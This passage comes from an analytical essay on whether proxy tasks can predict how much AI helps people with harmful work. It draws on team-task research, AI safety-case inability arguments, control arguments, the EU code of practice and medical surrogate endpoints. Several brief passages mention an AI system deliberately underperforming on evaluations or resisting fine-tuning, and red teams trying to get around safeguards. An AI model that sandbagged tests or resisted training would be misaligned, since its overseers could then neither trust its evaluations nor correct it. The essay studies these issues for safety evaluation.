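| McGrath's categories | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| None (predict the average of the training tasks) | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |

McGrath's categories predicted results no better than ignoring the task. Replacing them with the 24 features reduced the squared error by about 43% on both measures. MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), a press release about the study, similarly attributes "around 40-43%" of the variance to the task. The corresponding statistic is the out-of-sample R², which here compares a model with predicting the training average. A value of 0.4 would be well above the threshold of 0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues set for proxies in their main text.

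The second row of the table shows that most of the improvement for strong advantage came from letting a task have each of McGrath's features to some degree instead of assigning it to one category. For weak advantage, that change barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from adding features from the other schemes. A short feature list that predicts one outcome well can therefore fail on a closely related one.

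An error of 0.28 is still large for many decisions. Strong advantage is a ratio, with 1 meaning that the group did as well as the best individual, so a task predicted at 1.1 could easily turn out at 0.85. The model is useful for finding the kinds of task on which groups tend to do well, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular group will beat a manager's best employee. A regulator would have the same difficulty predicting whether uplift will exceed a fixed threshold.

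Five test tasks are also very few. Hu and colleagues report that the full model's error on strong advantage was 0.093 lower than the categories' error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.054 to 0.131. They calculated this interval by resampling data points from the third wave, so it covers only how the comparison might vary on those five tasks. The uncertainty about how the model would do on five different tasks is probably a good deal larger.

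### Which features predicted most

To see which features the model relied on, Hu and colleagues shuffled one feature's values at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Whether a task has a demonstrably correct answer mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the model's error on strong advantage and 15% on weak advantage. Creativity came next, at just over 10% for both. The third feature accounted for only about 5%. For strong advantage it was whether the work divides into parts, and for weak advantage it was uncertainty about whether a solution will work.

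The ranking partly reflects how the researchers grouped the features. Demonstrable correctness combines seven of the 24 ratings, so shuffling it removes more information than shuffling a single rating. The grouping was sensible because the seven ratings overlap, but the ranking doesn't mean that one simple question captures most of what matters.

Groups did better on creative tasks, tasks with demonstrable answers and work that divides easily, and worse where solutions were uncertain. These effects depend on one another, as the advertisements show. The MIT Sloan press release leaves out this dependence and reports that individuals tended to do better on more creative tasks, although creativity raised the model's predictions for groups.

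The importance of a feature also changed with the outcome being predicted. Whether a task has more than one best solution ranked fifth for predicting strong advantage but second from last for predicting weak advantage. Both measures come from the same people doing the same tasks and differ only in the comparison. So two tasks can be similar for one purpose and different for another, which no general-purpose similarity score can reflect.

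So uplift researchers can't borrow the weights from this study. When a task has a correct answer, groups benefit because members recognise the answer when one of them finds it. Someone using a chatbot may benefit for a similar reason, if they can check what it suggests. But the business problem on which consultants did worse with GPT-4 also had a correct answer, so a task feature may not even affect AI help in the same direction as it affects teamwork.

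### Short games and long projects

Hu and colleagues restricted the map to laboratory tasks, which are short, self-contained and require little training. They write that these properties "rarely hold" for work in organisations, where teams respond to changing conditions and do specialised tasks within long projects. They argue that the method could in principle cover such work, but researchers would have to redefine what counts as a task, pay more attention to specialised skills and describe instances of tasks rather than classes. They caution that this will not be trivial.

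Months of covert laboratory work would be further from the tasks on the map than most of what organisations do. The five test tasks came from the same collection of 102 as the training tasks, were about as long, and used the same software and pool of participants. The study therefore shows that features can predict results on new tasks of a familiar kind. A harder test would leave out all the tasks in one region of the map, for example by fitting the model to the quickest and simplest tasks and predicting results on the longest and most specialised ones. If the predictions failed even that test, nobody should trust them for weapons work.

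Short tasks also reduced the number of participants the study needed. Because each person or group did five tasks, 1,231 people were enough to cover 20. An uplift trial that lasts a week usually gives one result per participant, so at the median trial size of 110, covering 20 tasks would take 2,200 people. That is still far fewer than the roughly 27,000 needed to validate the similarity index, which requires pairs of tasks. A model that predicts uplift from features needs only a varied set of tasks, though noisy results would still limit what it could learn.

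### Designing experiments as a set

The Task Space study is part of a wider programme that Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) call integrative experiment design in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. The title refers to Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists were asking nature one yes-or-no question after another and never putting the answers together. Almaatouq and colleagues think this is still true. In their account, a researcher usually tests a theory with one experiment and treats whatever the theory doesn't mention as irrelevant. Another researcher makes different choices about the task, time limit or rewards, and when the results disagree, nobody can tell why.

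They propose listing these choices at the start. The possible settings and participants together form a design space, in which each point is an experiment someone could run. Researchers sample experiments from across the space, develop theories that explain the results, and test those theories on further samples. The companion website for the Task Map at the University of Pennsylvania describes one way to do this, in which an algorithm picks the next task from the region with the least information so far.

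Much of this would suit uplift research. The design space includes the participants, so a study could vary their expertise or motivation along with the task.

The main objection is that covering a design space doesn't guarantee that the results apply to the real world. *Representative Design*, a commentary on the article, makes this argument and recommends an older approach from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which researchers sample the situations they want to generalise to. To learn how teams do in hospitals, for example, they would take a representative sample of the problems hospital teams face. A design space built from features may include many combinations that rarely occur and miss some that are common.

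The objection seems right for most subjects, and researchers could combine the two approaches by sampling more heavily where real cases are frequent. But Brunswik's approach is mostly unavailable for harmful tasks, because nobody can run experiments on a sample of real attacks. Researchers could still use past cases and expert judgement to describe the conditions attackers work under, then choose safe tasks that share them. The sample would be more relevant, but the effect on the real task would still be unmeasured.

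If researchers settle on a list of task features before they understand how AI helps, they may spend years sampling a space that lacks the feature that matters. Hu and colleagues expect to add and remove features as results come in. They suggest that tasks with the same values on every listed feature but different results are a sign that a feature is missing.

### Do task features predict how much AI helps?

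Nobody seems to have repeated the Task Space test with AI assistance as the outcome. Recent work shows that the effect of AI varies from task to task, even among very easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people working with and without AI on 24 simple tasks. AI significantly reduced mental effort on 17 of them but made people slower on five. One of the five was naming the colour produced by mixing white and black, where asking the AI presumably took longer than answering the question.

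Researchers already make claims about which features determine whether a result applies to new tasks, usually without testing them. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied people making advertisements with AI agents, and argue that their findings should apply to tasks that "share key features" with this one. The features they list are combining text and images, going through several rounds of revision, and having objective measures of quality. They also say that whether AI raises or lowers quality will depend on the task and on what the AI can do, which leaves the most important part of the prediction open.

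Their list also shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a task has a given feature. Ju and Aral describe a setting with objective measures of quality, while the raters for the Task Map gave Advertisement Writing a low score for demonstrable correctness. Both descriptions can be accurate, because researchers may be able to measure an advertisement's success afterwards even though the people writing it can't tell which version is better. What people can check while they work seems more relevant for predicting how they work.

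*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. An estimated 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is weak evidence about any particular task.

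The strongest predictor of how much AI helped was whether the AI or the person did better alone. People gained a lot only where the AI did better. This pattern appeared mainly in tasks that involve making a decision, where the AI's lead was larger than in tasks that involve creating something. Gains were also larger when people and AI divided the work, and when the AI explained its answers. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, which is a reason not to base a map of uplift entirely on cheap online experiments.

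None of this is yet a method for predicting uplift. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call these comparisons exploratory and note that the features overlap across studies, so tasks on which people and AI divide the work may also differ in other ways. They also looked for patterns in results they already had, whereas Hu and colleagues predicted results on tasks they had held back.

Part of the main pattern could also be an artefact. If a control group happens to do badly, the AI will look stronger than people and the gain from AI will look larger, because both comparisons use the same control score. Researchers could avoid this by splitting the control group, using one half to judge who is stronger and the other half to calculate the gain.

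Relative ability would still be a promising feature to add to a map of uplift, because it captures the match between a task and a particular model, which experts' ratings of the task alone can miss. Researchers would have to measure it again for each model, but that takes little work on written tasks. It is harder to measure for laboratory work, because a chatbot can't handle materials by itself and so has no score to compare with a person's.

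## Arguing from failure on an easier task

Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, and we can conclude this without rating the two swims on 18 features. Difficulty ordering applies the same reasoning to harmful tasks, whether an AI system attempts them alone or a person attempts them with its help. If every student in the invented trial had failed the biology exercise even with AI, the adviser could have argued that they would also fail at weapons work.

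Researchers have worked this argument out most fully for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and describes growing support for using them on the most advanced AI systems.

### Six premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. Its conclusion is that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if nobody restricts it. They compare such a system to an infant, who can't steal a diamond whether or not anyone is guarding it. The argument has six premises:

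1. A red team, meaning a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, has identified the strategies that users or AI systems could pursue.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has on these tasks.
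5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with users and with the system itself.

The inference from proxy to target depends on the proxy testing something that the target requires. The two tasks needn't be alike in any other way (swimming in a pool is not much like swimming the Channel), so the argument avoids most of the problems of the similarity index.

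But a necessary condition is a demanding standard for a proxy, and Clymer and colleagues' examples don't meet it. Their proxy for a chatbot helping terrorists develop a biological weapon is answering more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. A chatbot that answers 40% correctly would fail, yet those answers might include the few things a particular user couldn't find elsewhere. Their proxy for a system copying itself and earning money online is setting up a Mechanical Turk account in a web browser. A system could fail because it uses browsers poorly, but still copy itself and earn money once a human accomplice has set up the account.

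### "Easier" has to hold for every route

Suppose the harmful task is breaking into a company's network, which an attacker can do either by finding a flaw in the company's software or by tricking an employee. Testers give novices practice software with flaws that are easier to find than real ones. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
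| Proxy: find a flaw in practice software | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Find a flaw in the company's software | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Trick an employee | 5% | 20% | 4 |

The AI system doesn't help novices break in through software flaws, but it quadruples the success rate of anyone who tries to trick an employee instead. The testers see no uplift with software flaws and wrongly conclude that the system doesn't help novices break in at all.

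Averaging makes this mistake easy to miss. Suppose experts rate the difficulty of the practice software at 5 out of 10, finding a real flaw at 9 and tricking an employee at 3. The proxy is easier than the average route (6) but harder than tricking an employee. Attackers choose their route, so the proxy has to be easier than the easiest one. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, and nobody can compare a proxy with a route they haven't identified.

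An attacker needs only one route to the target but has to complete every step of it. If there are three routes of four steps each, testers can rule out the target by finding one impossible step in each route, so three failures could be enough. To show that the danger is real, they would have to show that someone can complete all four steps of one route and join them together.

The argument also requires that nobody else can supply the step the AI system can't do. If the user can do that step, the user and the system together may still be able to complete the harmful task. Tests of the system alone don't show this, but an uplift trial can show it for the kind of user who took part.

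### From scenario to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In its main example, a person without technical expertise uses AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.

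Testers derive proxy tasks from each scenario, in this case two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles where the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding flaws and the other covers exploiting them. Exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network, can usually take the same form. Testers then decide whether to run the AI system automatically, with some human supervision, or in an uplift trial, and compare the scores with a threshold.

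The threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker above a non-expert. The system passes if it can't raise the non-expert to that level. Suppose apprentices using only internet search score 40 out of 100 and non-experts with AI score 30, so the system passes. If the apprentices in the study had practised on similar puzzles, and ordinary apprentices would score only 28, the system should have failed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes this kind of safety case less credible.

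They also use two different standards for a proxy. Their definition of proxy tasks requires performance on the proxy to correlate with the dangerous ability, but they consider a proxy adequate only if failure on it implies that the scenario is of no concern. The argument needs the second, stricter standard, because a safety case has to exclude systems that fail the proxy but are still dangerous, and there could be some even when the correlation is high.

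To limit the number of scenarios, Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a system that can't enable those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. This argument again relies on difficulty ordering, which seems weaker here than anywhere else in the template. The experiment with management consultants showed that how easy a task is for people can be a poor guide to whether AI can help with it. A non-expert may also fail at an easy task because he doesn't know what to ask, even though the same system helps a professional a great deal with a harder one.

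For attacks unlike any seen before, there is nothing to base a proxy on, so the template relies instead on monitoring and on taking the system offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that monitoring may be too slow, especially for models that anyone can download, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template's main strength is that it requires developers to list such objections, which it calls defeaters, next to the claims they threaten. Another defeater is that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the system does badly on. Listing defeaters does not make the overall argument sound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and expressly does not claim that it would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

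### When failure reflects the test

A proxy can be easier than the target overall but harder in one respect. If most novices need ten days for a biology exercise and the trial lasts a week, nearly everyone will fail, but an attacker with six months would not face that time limit. Unfamiliar software or a ban on ordinary tools can have the same effect. Testers can check for this by giving a few participants more time and better tools and seeing whether they still fail.

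A system may also seem unable to do a task because testers did too little to draw out its full ability. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, fine-tuning, and adding scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Clymer and colleagues treat fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check, but they describe several ways it can fail. The training may go wrong, there may be too few examples, or the system may be capable of an approach that the demonstrations don't show. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training.

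The number of attempts matters too. A system with a 20% chance of solving a problem will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but with five independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The higher figure applies to an attacker who can tell which attempt worked and try again safely. Some developers report results this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares disclosures about models from eight companies, includes best-of-five results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

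The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues suggest that limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, while skilled ones require the best available methods. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* goes further, arguing that companies underestimate risk because they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task. It reports that only OpenAI had committed to such testing, with limited evidence that it had followed through.

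Clymer and colleagues propose handling the remaining uncertainty with a margin of safety. Developers test the system on progressively easier versions of the dangerous task. If it manages only the simplest, better scaffolding is unlikely to enable it to do the full task. This margin makes the argument convincing for a very weak model such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but it helps much less once a system passes all but the hardest version.

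### What a pass or a fail is worth

Clymer and colleagues write that developers can easily show that a system is dangerous by having it pass a range of proxy tasks, but that showing it is not dangerous is harder. The researcher Luca Righetti made a seemingly opposite observation in 2024, that a system that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

Both views are partly right, because they are about different steps. The first step is inferring from a test result whether the system can do the proxy. A pass proves that it can, but a fail may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The second step is inferring from an easy proxy whether the system can do the target. If it really can't do the proxy, it can't do the target either, but success on the proxy doesn't show that it can do the target. Clymer and colleagues' remark holds only if the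 proxies together cover everything the target requires.

An invented example shows how much each result is worth. Suppose 20% of systems could really help someone complete the target task.

| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy proxy, careful testers | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Easy proxy, weak effort | 60% | 15% | 11% | 50% |
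| Easy proxy, more capable generation | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |
| Hard proxy, more capable generation | 70% | 5% | 7% | 78% |

With careful testing, failing the proxy lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 2%. With weak testing effort, the reduction is about half as large. In the more capable generation, nearly every system passes the easy proxy, so a pass barely changes the chance of danger. Passing the hard proxy is far more informative, but some dangerous systems fail it.

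### The case for harder tests

Righetti argues that developers need something like the test in the last row. He describes how the evidence in biology kept falling short. Models did well on difficult knowledge questions, but knowing facts isn't the same as fixing a failed experiment. If a model passed a troubleshooting test, sceptics could reply that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask, and if it helped laypeople in a laboratory, that most terrorists don't have a proper one. Sceptics could object to Anthropic's acquisition trials in the same way, since participants only had to write plans.

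Each reply is reasonable, but together they mean that models could pass every existing test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Tests can also become outdated quickly. Righetti cites a set of microbiology questions on which language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

He proposes starting with a test that would convince the sceptics and working backwards. In his hypothetical test, non-experts try to complete an entire project with a relatively harmless virus in a basic laboratory. Half have AI mentors and half have only the internet, and each gets $50,000 and perhaps three months.

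One reader of the essay preferred tests at several levels, each corresponding to a different degree of danger. The same reader doubted that lack of manual skill offers much protection, because many people have some laboratory experience and an attacker need not be a complete beginner. Another objection was that if both groups often succeeded, the result would be alarming, but it would mean that AI was making little difference, so safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce the risk.

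Cost is a more practical problem. The trial would need about 280 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, and their budgets alone would total $14 million. The success rate could also be too low to learn much from, as it was in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Righetti recognises that the full version may be impractical and leaves open whether 5% or 50% success should trigger drastic action.

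His central point still holds despite these objections. If nobody agrees beforehand on what result would justify action, developers can always explain away a pass. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, took a similar position in a 2025 call for proposals. It asked for tests able to "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. These tests were to include the hardest tasks a threat requires, and to make systems work out the steps and combine them without supervision. Open Philanthropy also wanted low scores to indicate poor real-world performance. It will be hard to meet both aims with one test, as the last row of the table suggests, so easy proxies are still worth running for as long as systems fail them.

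### Once systems pass the easy proxies

The *International AI Safety Report* describes companies that added safeguards to their 2025 models. These companies could no longer point to failure on an easier task as evidence that their models were unable to help novices develop weapons, but they also had no test hard enough to show that the models would help. Given how bad the outcome could be, adding safeguards was a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

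Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but unable to scale, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. They expected developers to then turn to control arguments, which claim that safeguards prevent a capable system from causing harm.

Developers also argue from failure when they make control arguments. A red team tries to get around the safeguards and fails, and the developer infers that malicious users will fail too. But the red team may have a few weeks, whereas users have as long as the model is available, and one of them may find a method that the team missed. For the inference to hold, the testers' task has to be easier than the attackers', so the red team needs more time, information and access than an attacker would have.

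Arguments from inability are still useful for weaker models and for individual steps. For instance, a chatbot with no robotic equipment can't handle laboratory materials, but this rules out a route to harm only if the user can't handle them either.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes commitments that address some of these concerns. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

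The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations of the most advanced models to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results are well enough calibrated "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Companies may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and how varied it is.

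This is a modest standard, since a company could list every difference between its exercise and a real attack without knowing whether any of them changes the result. The definition is also about how the model behaves, while an uplift study needs to measure how people perform with it. The chapter lists human uplift studies among the acceptable methods but has no separate validity test for them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more specific practices for such studies, though only as suggestions.

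The chapter is stricter about elicitation, requiring testers to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting results from a model and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues had considered this very unlikely in 2024 models. For most risks and methods, the chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for designing and running an evaluation.

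Companies must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. If new developments seriously undermine the external validity of their tests, and with it that justification, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. Safety cases work similarly in other industries, where, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, developers maintain these documents until they retire the system.

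The chapter also contains a difficulty-ordering argument. A company can skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other reason to expect materially greater risk. A model could meet the benchmark condition and still be better at some skill that none of the benchmarks measures. The other conditions would exclude such a model only if someone had reason to suspect the difference.

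## Proxies that misled in medicine and explainable AI

Unlike biosecurity researchers, medical researchers can measure a proxy such as blood pressure and then wait to see which patients have strokes. They call the proxy a surrogate endpoint and the outcome the true endpoint. Researchers who study explainable AI (AI systems that give reasons for their answers) can also measure both. A proxy has misled people in each field, for different reasons.

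### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives, although nobody had shown that it did.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. According to its sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients with at least six extra beats an hour first took one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and everyone knew what they were taking. The researchers randomly assigned patients to an active drug or a placebo only if their extra beats had fallen by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. So a drug had already improved the surrogate in every patient the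 trial compared.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached the second stage by March 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped using both. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A follow-on trial of moricizine also ended early because of excess deaths.

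*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a more dangerous rhythm than extra beats. The patients in the trial had mild symptoms or none, so treating them extended the drugs to a new group because the drugs suppressed extra beats, a surrogate outcome.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier drug company data on more than 3,000 patients gave no indication of so serious an effect, though *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* mentions earlier signs that flecainide could disturb the heart's rhythm, particularly in people with heart disease. Some heart patients die whatever they take, so without a randomised comparison it is hard to tell how many deaths a drug has caused. Red-teaming without a control group has a similar weakness.

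Doctors may then have made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they did this without direct evidence. In their preliminary report, the trial's investigators had called the result's relevance to other patients unknown.

### A path that the proxy leaves out

Besides suppressing extra beats, the drugs affected survival in a way that a count of those beats doesn't capture, and this harm outweighed any good the suppression may have done. A proxy can fail when an intervention affects the target outcome through a path that the proxy doesn't include.

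The researchers could not say exactly how the drugs led to the extra deaths. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 and 5. But most nonfatal events, including fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so adding them to the proxy would have done little to reveal the danger. This is a reason for caution when someone proposes to fix a weak proxy by measuring more things.

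Similar failures have occurred elsewhere in medicine. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, fluoride raised bone density but increased fractures, and hormone therapy after menopause improved blood fats but led to more heart attacks. Lists of failures like this don't show how often surrogates fail.

In an uplift trial, the missing path could be AI helping or hindering at a stage the exercise omits. Suppose the students' biology exercise provides working equipment and complete instructions. If an AI system is most useful for recovering from unexpected problems, the exercise will understate its effect on a project where such problems are common. If the system's advice contains an error that only matters at a later stage, the exercise will overstate the effect.

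### What Prentice required of a surrogate

In 1989, the same year as the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four criteria for checking this:

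1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint.
4. Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the true endpoint.

The fourth criterion requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the proxy. Extra heartbeats were associated with death, and the drugs changed the rates of both. But if the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, the patients taking them should have died less often than those on placebo, and they died more often.

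The criteria are hard to use. Researchers who have already shown that a treatment changes survival have little need for a surrogate. The fourth criterion also requires proof that no treatment effect remains after accounting for the surrogate, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none.

One attempted solution was to estimate the proportion of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues tried this on two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. Their estimate was 134%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%. The quantity isn't really a proportion, because it can exceed 100%. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but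 of limited practical use.

They still suggest a useful question about an uplift trial. If one student finished the exercise alone and another finished it with AI, would they be equally likely to succeed at the target, the first still working alone and the second still using AI? There is little reason to expect so. The first student has shown skill that will probably be useful again, but the second may have depended on the AI system, which might help much less with the next task.

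### Association across patients and across trials

Later work replaced the criteria with two measurements. The patient-level association measures whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true endpoint. The trial-level association measures whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint. One group of patients is enough to measure the patient-level association, but measuring the trial-level association requires several randomised trials that recorded both endpoints.

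*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a proxy that predicted patients' outcomes better than it predicted the effects of treatments. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and some of them have no cancer left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had relapses and other serious events, including death, at 0.44 times the rate of the rest. Yet how much a treatment raised the share of patients with no remaining cancer barely predicted how much it improved their later outcomes (trial-level R² = 0.03).

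Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. Those are fair reasons to doubt the figure of 0.03, but the patient-level association still doesn't replace the missing evidence.

The two can differ because patients with milder disease tend to do well on both endpoints whatever treatment they get, and because the treatment may affect survival directly. Doctors also respond to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer after the first drugs, those patients may catch up, and the better first drug then shows no survival advantage. Similarly, an attacker who notices a failed step could look for other help, which a short exercise may not allow.

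The same thing could happen with AI systems. Suppose researchers could measure both a proxy and its target in four groups of 100 people. One group has no AI, and each of the others has a different AI system. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Finish proxy | Complete target, of those who finished proxy | Complete target, of the rest | Complete target, total | U on proxy | U on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
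| No AI | 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 10 | | |
| System A | 30 | 12 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| System B | 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 60 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| System C | 50 | 13 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In every group, people who finished the proxy were at least six times as likely to complete the target as those who didn't. But across the three systems, the correlation between the two uplift ratios is exactly zero.

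The true uplift ratio is 1, but a researcher who had seen only the control group's results on the target might estimate 1.75. They would expect 40% of the people who finished the proxy with System B to complete the target, along with 2.5% of the rest, for a total of 17.5 successes. They would be wrongly assuming that the people System B helped to finish the proxy are as capable as those who finished it alone.

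Estimating uplift on the target task therefore requires a trial-level association, because only that shows how effects on one task carry over to the other. A strong association across people has other uses, such as identifying which unaided volunteers could probably do the target task.

### How strong the association should be

Vaccaro and colleagues rightly correlate effects, but they base their minimum correlation of 0.25 on behavioural science standards for predictive validity. Those standards usually concern how well a person's test score predicts that person's later performance, which is closer to a patient-level question.

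Medicine can be far stricter. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* describes how a German institute that assesses treatments counts a trial-level association as high only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Even one of medicine's successful proxies would miss the German threshold. In one type of early breast cancer, effects on survival without a relapse predict effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85, based on eight trials and 21,480 patients, but the confidence interval starts at 0.67. Uplift research has far less data, so demanding the same certainty would mean rejecting every proxy.

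A validated surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on the time before the cancer progressed and effects on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues explain in a 2022 review that the surrogate had performed well when patients had few other drugs available after their cancer progressed. They also warn that a relationship estimated from older drugs may not hold for a drug that works in a new way. The same concern applies to new AI models, which appear much more often than new classes of cancer drug.

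Testing a proxy under varied conditions is probably the best protection against being misled by it. Buyse and colleagues argued in 2000 that differences between trials increase confidence in a surrogate if the relationship between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome holds across trials. Researchers validating an uplift proxy on safe tasks should therefore include weak and strong models, and novices as well as experts, even though this makes the results messier.

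### Predicting an AI's decision or making one's own

Researchers often judge an AI system's explanations by asking people to use them to predict what the system will decide. But the explanations are usually meant to help people make better decisions of their own. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both tasks with the same material.

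Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, participants saw inductive explanations, which were four pictures of meals the AI classed as similar. For the other half, they saw deductive explanations, which listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

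In the proxy experiment, 183 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real-task experiment, 102 people from the same site judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| Measure | Proxy, inductive | Proxy, deductive | Real task, inductive | Real task, deductive |
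|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Trust and preference reversed. People predicting the AI's decisions favoured the pictures, while people making their own decisions favoured the ingredient lists.

Accuracy in the proxy experiment was 64% with either kind of explanation. On the real task, overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either. It differed only when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and each person saw only about three such cases with each kind of explanation. So the proxy experiment didn't detect a difference that matters, but its participants weren't more accurate with the worse kind of explanation.

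The proxy's participants preferred the explanation that was better for catching errors, but a designer who followed the preferences of people doing the real task would have chosen the worse one. This supports the paper's other main conclusion, that people don't necessarily perform better with a system they trust more.

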